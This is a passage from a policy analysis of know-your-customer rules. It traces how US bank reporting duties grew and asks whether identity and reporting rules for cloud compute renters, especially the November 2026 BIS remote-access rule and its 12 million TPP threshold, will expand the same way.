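Congress has twice tried to make the system collect less information or collect it more selectively. In 1994 it passed the Money Laundering Suppression Act, after testimony that the number of cash reports was hindering investigators. The Act exempted banks' dealings with other banks and government agencies from cash reporting, and let banks exempt many regular business customers. It also set the Treasury a goal of cutting the number of cash reports from banks by 30 percent.

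The cut did not last. In the 2001 PATRIOT Act, which also expanded many other duties, Congress found that some banks were ignoring the exemptions or filing reports on exempt customers anyway, and that the volume was again interfering with law enforcement. GAO reported in 2008 that banks found the exemption paperwork burdensome and worried that examiners would criticize their mistakes. Filing an unnecessary report was safer than claiming an exemption, and software could do it at little cost.

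Some of the complaints about volume came from law enforcement, so this episode counts against the idea that officials always want more data. It supports the explanation based on blame, but here the blame falls on the banks. Congress allowed them to report less but did not change what would happen to a bank that used that permission wrongly.

The 2020 Act was a weaker attempt at reduction. It required the Treasury to review the reporting thresholds and look for ways to streamline reports, but it also created the ownership register and extended the BSA to antiquities dealers. The new duties had supporters in law enforcement, while the reviews depended on agencies to question their own work. The Treasury's report on the thresholds was due in January 2022 and had not appeared by September 2026.

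The government loosened the rules in 2025 and 2026, which is harder to reconcile with a theory of permanent growth. It cut back the ownership register, repeat checks on companies' owners and some of the paperwork behind suspicious activity reports. Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, regulators would take action only over serious or systemic failures in a bank's program, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The proposal is more promising than the 1994 Act because it addresses the fear of enforcement that made banks file too many reports.

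Businesses had always borne the costs, so that alone can't explain why relief came when it did. The administration was sympathetic to complaints about regulation, and officials had begun to face blame for burdening small firms and for banks closing customers' accounts. There had also been no recent attack on the scale of September 11, which would have made a missing report look worse than an unnecessary one.

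The administration that reduced duties for company owners and banks also lowered the cash-reporting threshold for money transmitters near the border and sought more scrutiny of immigrants and activists' funders. Rules became lighter for groups with strong trade associations or many voters and heavier for groups with less influence in Washington. The real test of the April proposal will come when a bank uses its new discretion not to file a report on a customer who turns out to be a terrorist.

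## Identity rules for cloud compute customers, 2021 to 2026

While banks were asking for lighter identification duties, the US government was trying to impose similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. A broad rule took almost six years to come into force, and it covers data centers abroad. American providers still have no general federal duty to find out who is renting their machines in the United States.

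| Scheme | Who checks whom | From what size | What they keep | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | US cloud providers check foreign customers | Any account | Identity, payment and contact details, and internet addresses with times of access | Stands, but instructs only the Commerce Department |
| Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Cloud providers check all large customers | A compute threshold that the government reassesses | Identity records | Never became law |
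| Commerce Department proposal (January 2024) | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers check foreign customers | Any account, with extra reports on large AI training runs | Similar details, for two years after the account closes | No final rule |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of large computing clusters check customers, American or foreign | Enough compute to train a very large model | Identity, business purpose, payment and access records, for seven years | Vetoed |
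| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Chip sellers check foreign data centers, which check their own customers | More than 12 million aggregate TPP | The data center's customer checks | In force |

### From hackers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, out of concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. He also told the department to propose rules for banning or restricting accounts from particular countries, a power much like the Treasury's over foreign banks under section 311 of the PATRIOT Act. Providers had no duties under the order until Commerce wrote regulations, and Commerce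 took three years to propose any.

By then officials had a second reason to check customers, which was to learn who was training the most capable AI models. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for banking-style checks had this aim, so it would have ignored small customers. President Biden combined the two aims in Executive Order 14110, signed that October, by telling Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the order covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train on a very large cluster.

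Few customers could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, the customer needs about 32,000 H100s for three months.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal had a separate requirement for each aim. The first would require providers to identify all foreign customers, even those on a free trial, and ask companies about their beneficial owners. Providers would also have to certify their identification programs to the department every year and make foreign resellers run the same checks. The second would require providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. A student in Lagos who rented one server for a class would have to identify herself. An AI laboratory in Abu Dhabi would too, and its provider might also have to report its training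 runs.

The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 and has not issued a final rule. Unlike FinCEN with its cryptocurrency plans, it does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, so the proposal is probably still technically pending. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require reports on training runs. Trump's own 2021 order still stands, so the department could finish the identification part of the proposal without a new order.

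### CDT's objections and the Stored Communications Act

The first objection from CDT, a digital-rights group, is that Americans would have to prove their nationality too. This is hard to avoid, because a foreign hacker could lie if providers took customers' word that they were American.

CDT also argued that some of the disclosures are prohibited by the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that covers companies that store or process data for the public. It generally stops them from giving the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies or the customer's consent. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have sent the Commerce Department a customer's details and a description of the training run without any of these, and a president cannot override an act of Congress by executive order.

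Bank customers have no equally strong argument, because the Right to Financial Privacy Act exempts reports that federal regulations require, while the Stored Communications Act has no such general exemption. Commerce could reply that the emergency-powers statute behind both executive orders is also an act of Congress. It would be safer for providers to obtain customers' consent in their terms of service, though customers would have little choice about giving it.

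The objection applies mainly to reports on training runs. A provider that checks a passport and keeps the record in its own files has not disclosed anything to the government.

### California's attempt to cover Americans

SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, included a section on companies that operate large computing clusters. It would have treated American and foreign customers alike, so operators would not have had to tell them apart. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was and why they wanted the computing power. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to shut the customer's machines down promptly. California's attorney general could have asked for the records.

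The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, so the checks would have affected few customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, not to the customer checks. The narrower AI safety law he signed a year later, SB 53, puts duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

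### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies kept renting chips they could not legally buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there served customers in China, according to National Law Review (2026).

One supplier of this computing power was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possible export violations. It is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

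The following week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the agency is still taking comments. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so the Megaspeed affair probably influenced its timing more than its content.

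BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing the rule. The Treasury houses FinCEN, which may be one reason the rule relies heavily on customer checks. But BIS has long published its own know-your-customer guidance for exporters, so the influence of banking rules is only a guess.

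The rule's main purpose is to stop companies from renting the chips that export controls prevent them from buying. BIS links such rentals to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Hacking, the original concern in 2021, is therefore still one of the reasons for the rule.

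BIS had already imposed KYC rules for compute on a small group of Chinese buyers. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, set conditions for licenses to sell certain chips to China. One requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

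### The 12 million TPP threshold

Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. TPP provided to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries also counts toward the total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the license requirement simply by choosing not to find out.

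Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in the group. National Law Review worked out how much hardware crosses the threshold:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
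| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is much less computing power than the earlier schemes were meant to cover. At the same assumed 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s running for a year would perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Renting them would cost about $17 million, assuming $2.50 per chip-hour. A mid-sized technology company could spend that much without trying to build a leading AI model.

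The threshold is also lower than one in the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide limits on chip exports. That rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license. The Trump administration never enforced it and has now formally rescinded most of it. The old threshold counted chips shipped, whereas the new one counts computing power that customers can use.

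A provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, because the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads. But it is unclear whether a provider must also add together the computing power used by separate Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two unrelated companies from China each rent 400 H100s, the data center is over the threshold if their use is combined, but well under it if each company is counted separately.

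### Checking the customer's customers

A bank identifies its own customer. The new rule makes a chip seller responsible for knowing about its customer's customers, whom it may never have dealt with. Suppose a data center in Finland orders 2,000 chips from a server maker:

1. The server maker asks the data center for information about its own customer checks, which must be detailed enough to show to BIS.
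2. The checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers.
3. If the answers show that customers from those countries will get more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the server maker applies for a license. BIS decides case by case.
4. If they don't, the server maker can ship the chips. It keeps records of the checks and warns the data center that serving such customers later will require BIS's permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

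If the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker can rebut the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships. If it ships without doing so, the presumption stands, and a willful violation of export law can lead to prison.

Without the presumption, a seller could avoid the license requirement by not asking questions, or a data center could help it do so by refusing to answer them. But the presumption treats a data center that has promised its customers confidentiality, or must obey a strict privacy law, the same as one that has something to hide. The Finnish company could face the same kind of choice that Belgian banks faced under FATCA.

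The ownership check is broader than the test for needing a license. Whether a company needs a license depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The check also covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by people located in a listed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as widening the concept of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. The wording sets no minimum stake, whereas banks generally need to look only for owners with 25 percent or more. If an investor in Shanghai owns 3 percent of a German start-up, the data center may have to record that stake even though the start-up can rent computing power without a license.

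BIS included the ownership check to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. The check is sensible because anyone can form a shell company to rent chips. But the seller relies on the data center's inquiries, which may rely on what the customer says about its owners, so a customer willing to lie to a bank could probably lie here too.

The rule also covers computing power that indirectly benefits a company from a listed country. If a Norwegian firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese retailer, or only provides the retailer with an AI model, the computing power can count toward the threshold. The data center may therefore need to know what its customers do for their own clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some companies will have to rewrite contracts to get this information. Data centers could have applied Egan and Heim's threshold with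 little more than billing records.

### Existing customers and past rentals

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If the Finnish data center first serves local customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a "transfer" of the chips, although they haven't moved, and the data center itself then needs a license. The rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, even a company that bought them second-hand.

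Data centers that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so a data center could lose a large customer if BIS is slow to process its application. BIS has not defined "significant", though it seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were never legal. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. Many companies thought this applied to Chinese buyers but not Chinese renters. BIS now says the requirement always covered chips for a data center where such a company had remote use of more than 50 percent of the total computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement to report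 themselves.

This older control, as BIS now interprets it, covers small data centers that the new threshold would miss. A facility with 200 H100s has only about 3.2 million TPP, but if one Chinese company rents most of them, the seller would have needed a license. The new threshold covers huge data centers even when Chinese customers use a small share of the capacity.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". FinCEN similarly concluded in 2013 that an existing definition already covered Bitcoin exchanges, but it had not told the exchanges otherwise. BIS, however, had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, so companies that rented to Chinese customers have a good argument that they acted in good faith.

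### Data centers in the United States and recommendation systems

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering this rule, though sanctions and other laws would still apply. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify such a customer.

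The gap seems to come from the limits of export law more than from a judgment that domestic rentals are safe. It weakens the security case for the rule, since a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to a foreign army as one trained in Finland. One defense of the gap is that chips in Virginia are easier to supervise because American police and courts can reach the provider, but they can act only if someone notices a problem, and the provider has no general duty to identify its customers.

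The other main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social media apps do. A seller doesn't need a license to supply computing power used only for these systems if it reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten, the report must include the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks performed. Katten also points out that the exception seems to conflict with the rule's introduction, which says that data centers serving these systems will need a license after 90 days.

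To use this exception, a data center operator has to know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them. The same chips can run a recommendation system in the morning and train a chatbot at night, so the operator would have to rely on the customer's promise or monitor the work more closely, which cloud customers with trade secrets most want to avoid.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the Act clearly extends to a foreign company that rents out computing time, because the customer never receives the chip. BIS's earlier advice rested on the same reasoning, and the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US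 extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate has not. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

BIS's best answer is that the 2018 Act also covers a change in an item's "end-use" within a foreign country. If a data center's chips stop serving a Finnish bank and start training a Chinese company's model, their use has arguably changed. The critics can reply that the data center is still using the chips for the same purpose, renting out computing time.

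BIS's claim of authority is stronger for new chips that a seller ships than for chips that a foreign company already owns. A shipment is plainly an export, and the agency has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. Its support for the bill weakens its case somewhat, though an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that businesses normally use to challenge federal regulations. Companies that depend on BIS for other licenses may also hesitate to sue it. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

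### A lender's demand on Nscale

Private contracts can also impose know-your-customer (KYC) duties on compute providers. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI, has a customer that is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. One of Nscale's lenders demanded that Nscale report suspicious use by that subsidiary. The demand resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions, but it came from a creditor instead of a government.

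The lender had an interest in asking because a company that borrows to buy chips repays the loan from its customers' rent. If a large customer breaks export law, the income may stop and the chips may become hard to resell. Lenders now have more reason to ask, because a ByteDance subsidiary anywhere in the world has a Chinese ultimate parent and can trigger the new rule. Katten advises lenders to check borrowers' compliance and add export-control terms to loan agreements, including terms that would put a borrower in default. It also suggests that data centers reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off.

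A private duty of this kind can be narrower than a law, since it may concern a single customer, and the borrower can negotiate it. But nobody outside the deal can comment on it, a court might never review what "suspicious" means, and the customer may not know the clause exists. A lender can also ask about a data center in Virginia, which the federal rule does not cover.

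## What the banking record predicts for compute customers

In December 2026, compute customers are roughly where American bank customers were in 1972. In both cases, a department with wide discretion has issued its first broad rule, and private companies still hold most of the records. Bank rules later came to serve more purposes, cover more businesses, require more data, open that data to more users and have greater consequences for customers. Each of these changes had its own cause, and only some of those causes apply to compute rules.

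Identity rules for compute customers could have little effect in their first few years and still matter later. Many banks ignored the BSA in its first decade. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce its reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

### Purposes

Bank rules took on new purposes because bank records, which can show where someone shops, travels and worships, help with almost any investigation. Compute records are less versatile. They show who rented chips, how many and for how long, which would help in investigations of AI, hacking or export fraud but rarely in a drug case.

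Within AI, identity checks could serve much wider purposes. Egan and Heim call their scheme a "flexible foundation" for oversight. If the government made AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, for example, a provider could check that a customer was meeting them before renting it any chips. Egan and Heim present this as an advantage, and it may be one, but the provider would then be checking customers' conduct as well as their identity.

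In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Ball (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would give lawyers, media companies, universities and everyone else whose income AI threatens a single place to lobby for restrictions. BIS, which issued the November rule, is not a central AI regulator. Its statute concerns exports, so a publisher could not easily persuade it to cut off a company that trains on copyrighted books. A domestic compute rule under a broader statute would be more exposed to such lobbying.

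This kind of growth will have begun when the government uses customer checks for something besides enforcing export controls, protecting national security or stopping hacking. Requiring cloud providers to confirm that an American customer complies with an AI safety law would count, even if it were good policy.

### Covered businesses

In banking, identity rules spread to more businesses because customers moved to those the rules left out, and the banks complained. The same pressures apply to compute. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented them instead, and a company that can no longer rent them in Finland may try to rent them in Virginia. Foreign data centers that lose customers to American ones will have a good reason to ask Washington to extend the rules to American data centers.

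Ball describes one round of this. In October 2022 the US restricted Chinese access to a narrow range of products. Smuggling and workarounds followed, and by January 2025 the government had written the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule. The next administration dropped most of it, so the controls don't always expand. But that administration's own rule of November 2026 tries to close three routes: remote access and, according to National Law Review, the diversion of chips through third countries and the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips at foreign factories.

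Egan and Heim also leave open whether "compute providers" should eventually include technology companies that use large clusters only for their own work. If included, those companies would monitor and keep records on themselves.

The clearest sign that identity rules are expanding would be a federal requirement that data centers in the United States identify their customers. A similar requirement for companies that sell access to finished AI models would go further, because those companies have far more customers.

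### A fixed line and faster chips

The November rule will come to cover smaller operations even if nobody amends it. According to National Law Review, exceeding the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips but only 223 of the newer B300s.

A data center with 300 H100s has about 4.7 million TPP, so it could rent every chip to Chinese companies and stay well below the line. If it replaces them with 300 B300s, it has 16.2 million TPP and can cross the line without adding any machines. Renting enough chips to reach the line also costs less with B300s. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the 223 B300s needed cost about $9.8 million a year, compared with about $17 million for 758 H100s at $2.50.

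The line for cash reports has moved in the same direction, but much more slowly.

| | Cash reports | Remote access rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed line | $10,000 | 12 million aggregate TPP |
| What it took to reach the line at first | $10,000 in 1970 money | 758 H100 chips |
| What it took later | $1,240 in 1970 money | 223 B300 chips |
| Time between the two | 54 years | About 3 years |
| Time for the line to halve, at that rate | About 18 years | About 20 months |

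Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and the B300's rating appears to depend on its speed with very low-precision numbers, which suit running a model better than training one. Even if the true rate were half this, the compute line would shrink about five times as fast as the cash line.

The compute threshold is harder to raise than the $10,000 one. Inflation has reduced what $10,000 is worth, so an official who leaves that figure unchanged can hardly claim that it still marks an unusual transaction. But 12 million TPP will provide the same amount of arithmetic in 2031 as it does now, and better algorithms will get more capable models out of it. An official who leaves the compute threshold unchanged can therefore say that the danger has not shrunk, although Egan and Heim accept that better defenses against misuse could justify a higher threshold, just as better algorithms could justify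 a lower one.

That argument is reasonable if the aim is to keep a certain capability away from a foreign army. It is weaker if the aim is to keep China behind the leading American laboratories, because those laboratories use more compute every year and 12 million TPP will become a smaller share of their total. Ball's objection to fixed thresholds applies in either case, because such thresholds eventually cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply.

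The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It puts extra duties on models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the compute behind leading systems has doubled about every six months. The EU can update the threshold, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

### Data collected

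Banks collected more customer information because investigators could always name another useful detail and the government did not pay to gather it. Compute providers would also bear the cost of collection. Unlike banks, they also face a technical change, as AI developers increasingly improve their systems after training.

A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computing power on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many solutions. Running a finished model is called inference. Caputo (2025), of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules aimed only at large training runs would then miss an important source of risk, so governments would have to extend them to inference. He sketches how that could work:

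1. A cloud provider tracks how much compute a customer spends on running a model.
2. It checks whether that amount exceeds, by a set margin, what it took to train the model.
3. Unless the customer is trusted or has permission, the provider reports the spending to a regulator.
4. The regulator investigates what the customer was doing.

Caputo concedes that this is more intrusive than monitoring large training runs, because someone has to learn what the compute was for. It might also fail, since a dangerous use may not need an exceptional amount of compute. He wrote in early 2025, when several laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their largest training runs. His argument holds even if larger training runs keep improving models, because a rule that counts only training compute would still leave out what inference adds.

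In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss a related idea. Software would look for dangerous content and for sudden jumps in a customer's use of compute. If both appeared together and the customer had no verified reason for them, the provider might inspect selected logs, much as a bank's alert can lead to a suspicious activity report. They say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether this would be legal or affordable, and they list contracts, privacy law and cost among the obstacles. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they are well placed to know the obstacles but may also have a commercial interest in them.

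The November rule is based on a data center's capacity, so it covers both training and inference. Only its exception for recommendation systems requires the data center's operator to know what the chips are used for. A general duty to record customers' purposes, beyond that exception, would show that this kind of growth had begun.

### Users of the data

Bank reports spread easily to more agencies because FinCEN keeps them in one database. Compute records have no central database for now. Data centers and chip sellers each keep their own, so an investigator has to know which company to ask.

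A central file may begin with routine reports. The November rule requires monthly reports tied to an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that receive chips in five countries, and a separate report for recommendation systems. Egan and Heim also want providers to share information with one another, because a customer who avoids a threshold by splitting work among several providers would otherwise be hard to catch. Once providers have pooled their records, an agency can request all of them together.

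An agreement that lets the FBI or a state police force search compute records without first naming a customer would be strong evidence that compute rules were following the same pattern as banking rules.

### Consequences for the customer

A bank can lose far more by serving the wrong customer than by refusing a legitimate one. The November rule's presumption of knowledge gives chip sellers nearly the same incentives, so a data center that wants more chips will prefer customers whose ownership is easy to explain.

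Refusals are therefore likely to come early. A German start-up with a small investor in Shanghai and a rival without one could both legally rent the same chips, but the start-up would need a lawyer to explain its shareholders. A nearly full data center would probably choose the rival. The start-up would have no government decision to appeal, just like a charity whose bank turns it away because checking it is too expensive.

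A Canadian-style freeze is much less likely, because protesters do not rent hundreds of AI chips. The harm would also be different, since a company that loses one provider can usually look for another, while a family whose bank account is frozen may be unable to buy food. A sudden cutoff could still ruin weeks of a company's work. Early evidence will probably come from a lawful company that says publicly it lost its provider over a minor shareholder.

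### The Cato Institute's eight premises

A Cato Institute essay makes the case for expecting creep by separating the logic of KYC for AI into eight premises:

1. Americans are generally free to do business, and companies and customers decide what records to keep.
2. Certain kinds of transactions carry a higher risk of crime.
3. Other ways to reduce that risk are missing or inadequate.
4. Reducing it requires knowing more about the customer.
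5. A business can tell precisely when a customer makes a risky transaction.
6. It will not collect unnecessary information, or at least will not misuse it.
7. Detection will lead to enforcement.
8. Enforcement will serve the common interest.

The essay accepts the first and disputes the rest. Its main example is an AI laboratory that must monitor customers doing "cyber-related" work, a phrase that could include routine software updates as well as break-in tests. A laboratory that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every doubtful case, and investigators would get "a bigger pile of reports, each less useful than a bank's". A hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang might also type the same request, and the gang would lie if asked to explain it.

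The Cato Institute also worries that stored descriptions of thousands of customers' security work would show an attacker where the weak points are. Its example assumes that a laboratory keeps logs for at least 30 days, and it expects regulators to push toward the five years that the BSA requires. The Institute would still accept KYC where a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

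The fifth premise is much safer for compute rental, because a provider can count chip-hours exactly, unlike "cyber-related activity". Chip-hour records also reveal less about a customer than requests to a model do. But the November rule's references to indirect ownership and indirect benefit are nearly as vague as the essay's example, and overcautious providers would respond by refusing customers rather than filing too many reports.

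The Cato Institute's forecast about record retention has already come true for exporters. US export regulations generally require them to keep records for at least five years, and this requirement doesn't oblige them to delete anything afterwards.

The essay is least convincing on whether bank reporting works, because it relies on Anthony's flawed comparison of $59 billion in costs with 275 investigations. Its proposal to try stiffer penalties and better-funded enforcement first is sensible for ordinary crime, but penalties will not deter a foreign military laboratory.

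### Reasons to expect less growth

Compute rules begin by covering far fewer people than banking rules did. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They expected it to affect a small number of customers at a few large providers that could afford to comply. This narrow scope is the best reason to doubt that compute rules will expand as banking rules did, but it applies more to their proposal than to the November rule, whose threshold is much lower and falls with every new generation of chips. Egan and Heim also expected a fixed threshold to cover more developers as training runs grew.

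As Egan and Heim point out, providers already know how much compute each customer uses, so the threshold itself does little harm to privacy. But when data already exist, it is easier to ask for more, as happened with banks' customer files under FATCA. Providers also hold details of the chips' network layout, power draw and data traffic. Ansari cites tests in which software used such measurements to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested this method on customers who disguise their work, but a government could use it to learn a fair amount about honest customers' activities without asking them for any more information.

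Most large renters are companies, and a company's choice of servers reveals little about anyone's religion or health. A court or legislature would be right to protect records of that choice less than a person's bank statement. But the company's beneficial owners are people, and Egan and Heim's draft list for each of them includes date and place of birth, nationality and home address.

The Stored Communications Act gives cloud customers a protection that bank customers lack, but it mainly restricts what a provider gives to the government. The November rule instead has foreign data centers give chip sellers information from their customer checks. The Act may do little to stop this sharing, even if it applies to those data centers.

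No general federal duty to report suspicious compute use appears to be in force. This matters because suspicious activity reports let officials expand bank rules without new laws, by telling banks to look for other kinds of activity. BIS can also change its list of red flags. However, a seller who sees a red flag has to stop and ask questions, without having to report the customer to the government.

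### What inference governance could borrow from banking

Some researchers want to copy more of the banking system. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to oversee AI while people are using it. It calls financial monitoring the closest existing model, ahead of drug safety and aviation, and draws three lessons from it.

His first lesson is that businesses can identify customers at very large scale if the law clearly defines which businesses must do it. The record supports this, but it does not show that identification achieves much, since criminals keep nearly all their money.

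The Treasury has the power to change the $10,000 reporting threshold but has never used it to keep up with inflation. Ansari's statement that financial reporting thresholds are "calibrated and updated over time rather than fixed in legislation" is therefore only half right. Because giving an agency the power to update a threshold is not enough, a compute rule would need a formula that updates the threshold automatically or a date on which it expires.

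The third lesson is that financial monitoring works despite evasion only because governments built bodies to coordinate it, including FATF and the Egmont Group, through which national financial intelligence units share information. Compute customers can also move between countries, so an international body would make the rules more effective. But like FATF, that body might add tasks and never drop any.

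Ansari sees limits to the comparison with banking, because government monitoring of individual requests to an AI system would be legally closer to intercepting communications than to collecting financial reports. If courts agreed, customers might get much stronger protection than bank records get under the third-party doctrine.

He also finds that none of the 20 methods is adequate against a state that runs AI on its own machines. If governments adopted them anyway, foreign states would still evade them, and officials could cite each failure as a reason to cover more businesses. His aviation example suggests a partial remedy. Aviation authorities separate safety reports from legal liability, so people can report problems more freely. A compute rule that did not punish honest mistakes would give providers less reason to report or refuse every doubtful customer.

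### A precedent where the limits mostly held

People cite banking partly because its identity rules expanded. American gun law also requires sellers to check their customers, but Congress has kept tight limits on what the federal government may do with the results.

The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibits federal regulations that would create a general registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales. The Brady Act of 1993 set up background checks on people who buy guns from licensed dealers. It requires the FBI to destroy its records of approved sales, except for a reference number and a date. The FBI at first kept those records for up to six months to audit the system, and a federal appeals court allowed this in 2000. Congress then cut the period to 24 hours in a 2004 spending law.

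The limits have not fully held. Dealers keep the forms that buyers fill in, and a dealer that closes must send them to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF now has hundreds of millions of these records, mostly as images that its staff cannot search by a buyer's name. In 2016 GAO found that two ATF data systems had not always complied with Congress's ban on centralizing dealers' records. Dealers could discard their forms after 20 years until 2022, when ATF told them to keep the forms indefinitely.

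Congress expanded other parts of the gun background check system openly. In 1996 it barred people convicted of domestic violence misdemeanors from owning guns, and in 2022 it broadened the definition of a dealer. These changes brought more people and businesses under the checks, but the federal government still has no general gun registry, so one kind of expansion does not automatically lead to the others.

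Gun owners had advantages that compute customers lack. They number in the tens of millions, many vote on this issue, and their organizations watch ATF closely. They also got the ban on a registry 12 years before the national background check system began. Bank customers, by contrast, got their main privacy statute eight years after the BSA, when investigators already relied on the records.

Compute customers are few and mostly unorganized. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have plenty of influence, but they mainly want permission to sell. A rule that let them sell more in return for keeping more customer records might suit them well.

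The gun laws show that limits can hold for decades under the right conditions. Those conditions are mostly missing for compute, so the gun laws are weak evidence that compute rules will stay small. They do suggest that it would help to pass a statute, before the government has a central file, that bans such a file and sets a deadline for destroying records.

### Which bank safeguards lasted

The 1972 exemption from copying checks for $100 or less is still in the Treasury's regulations. It lasted because it saved banks money and did little to hinder investigators. But nobody adjusted the figure for inflation, and $100 in 2024 was worth about $13 in 1972 money, so the safeguard now covers much less than it did.

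The requirement for a subpoena after a section 314(a) match has held up better. It suits banks because a formal demand protects them if a customer complains. Customers also still have the right to be notified and to object under the Right to Financial Privacy Act, though this right matters less as reporting duties grow.

The 1994 exemptions from cash reporting also remained law, but banks had little reason to use them.

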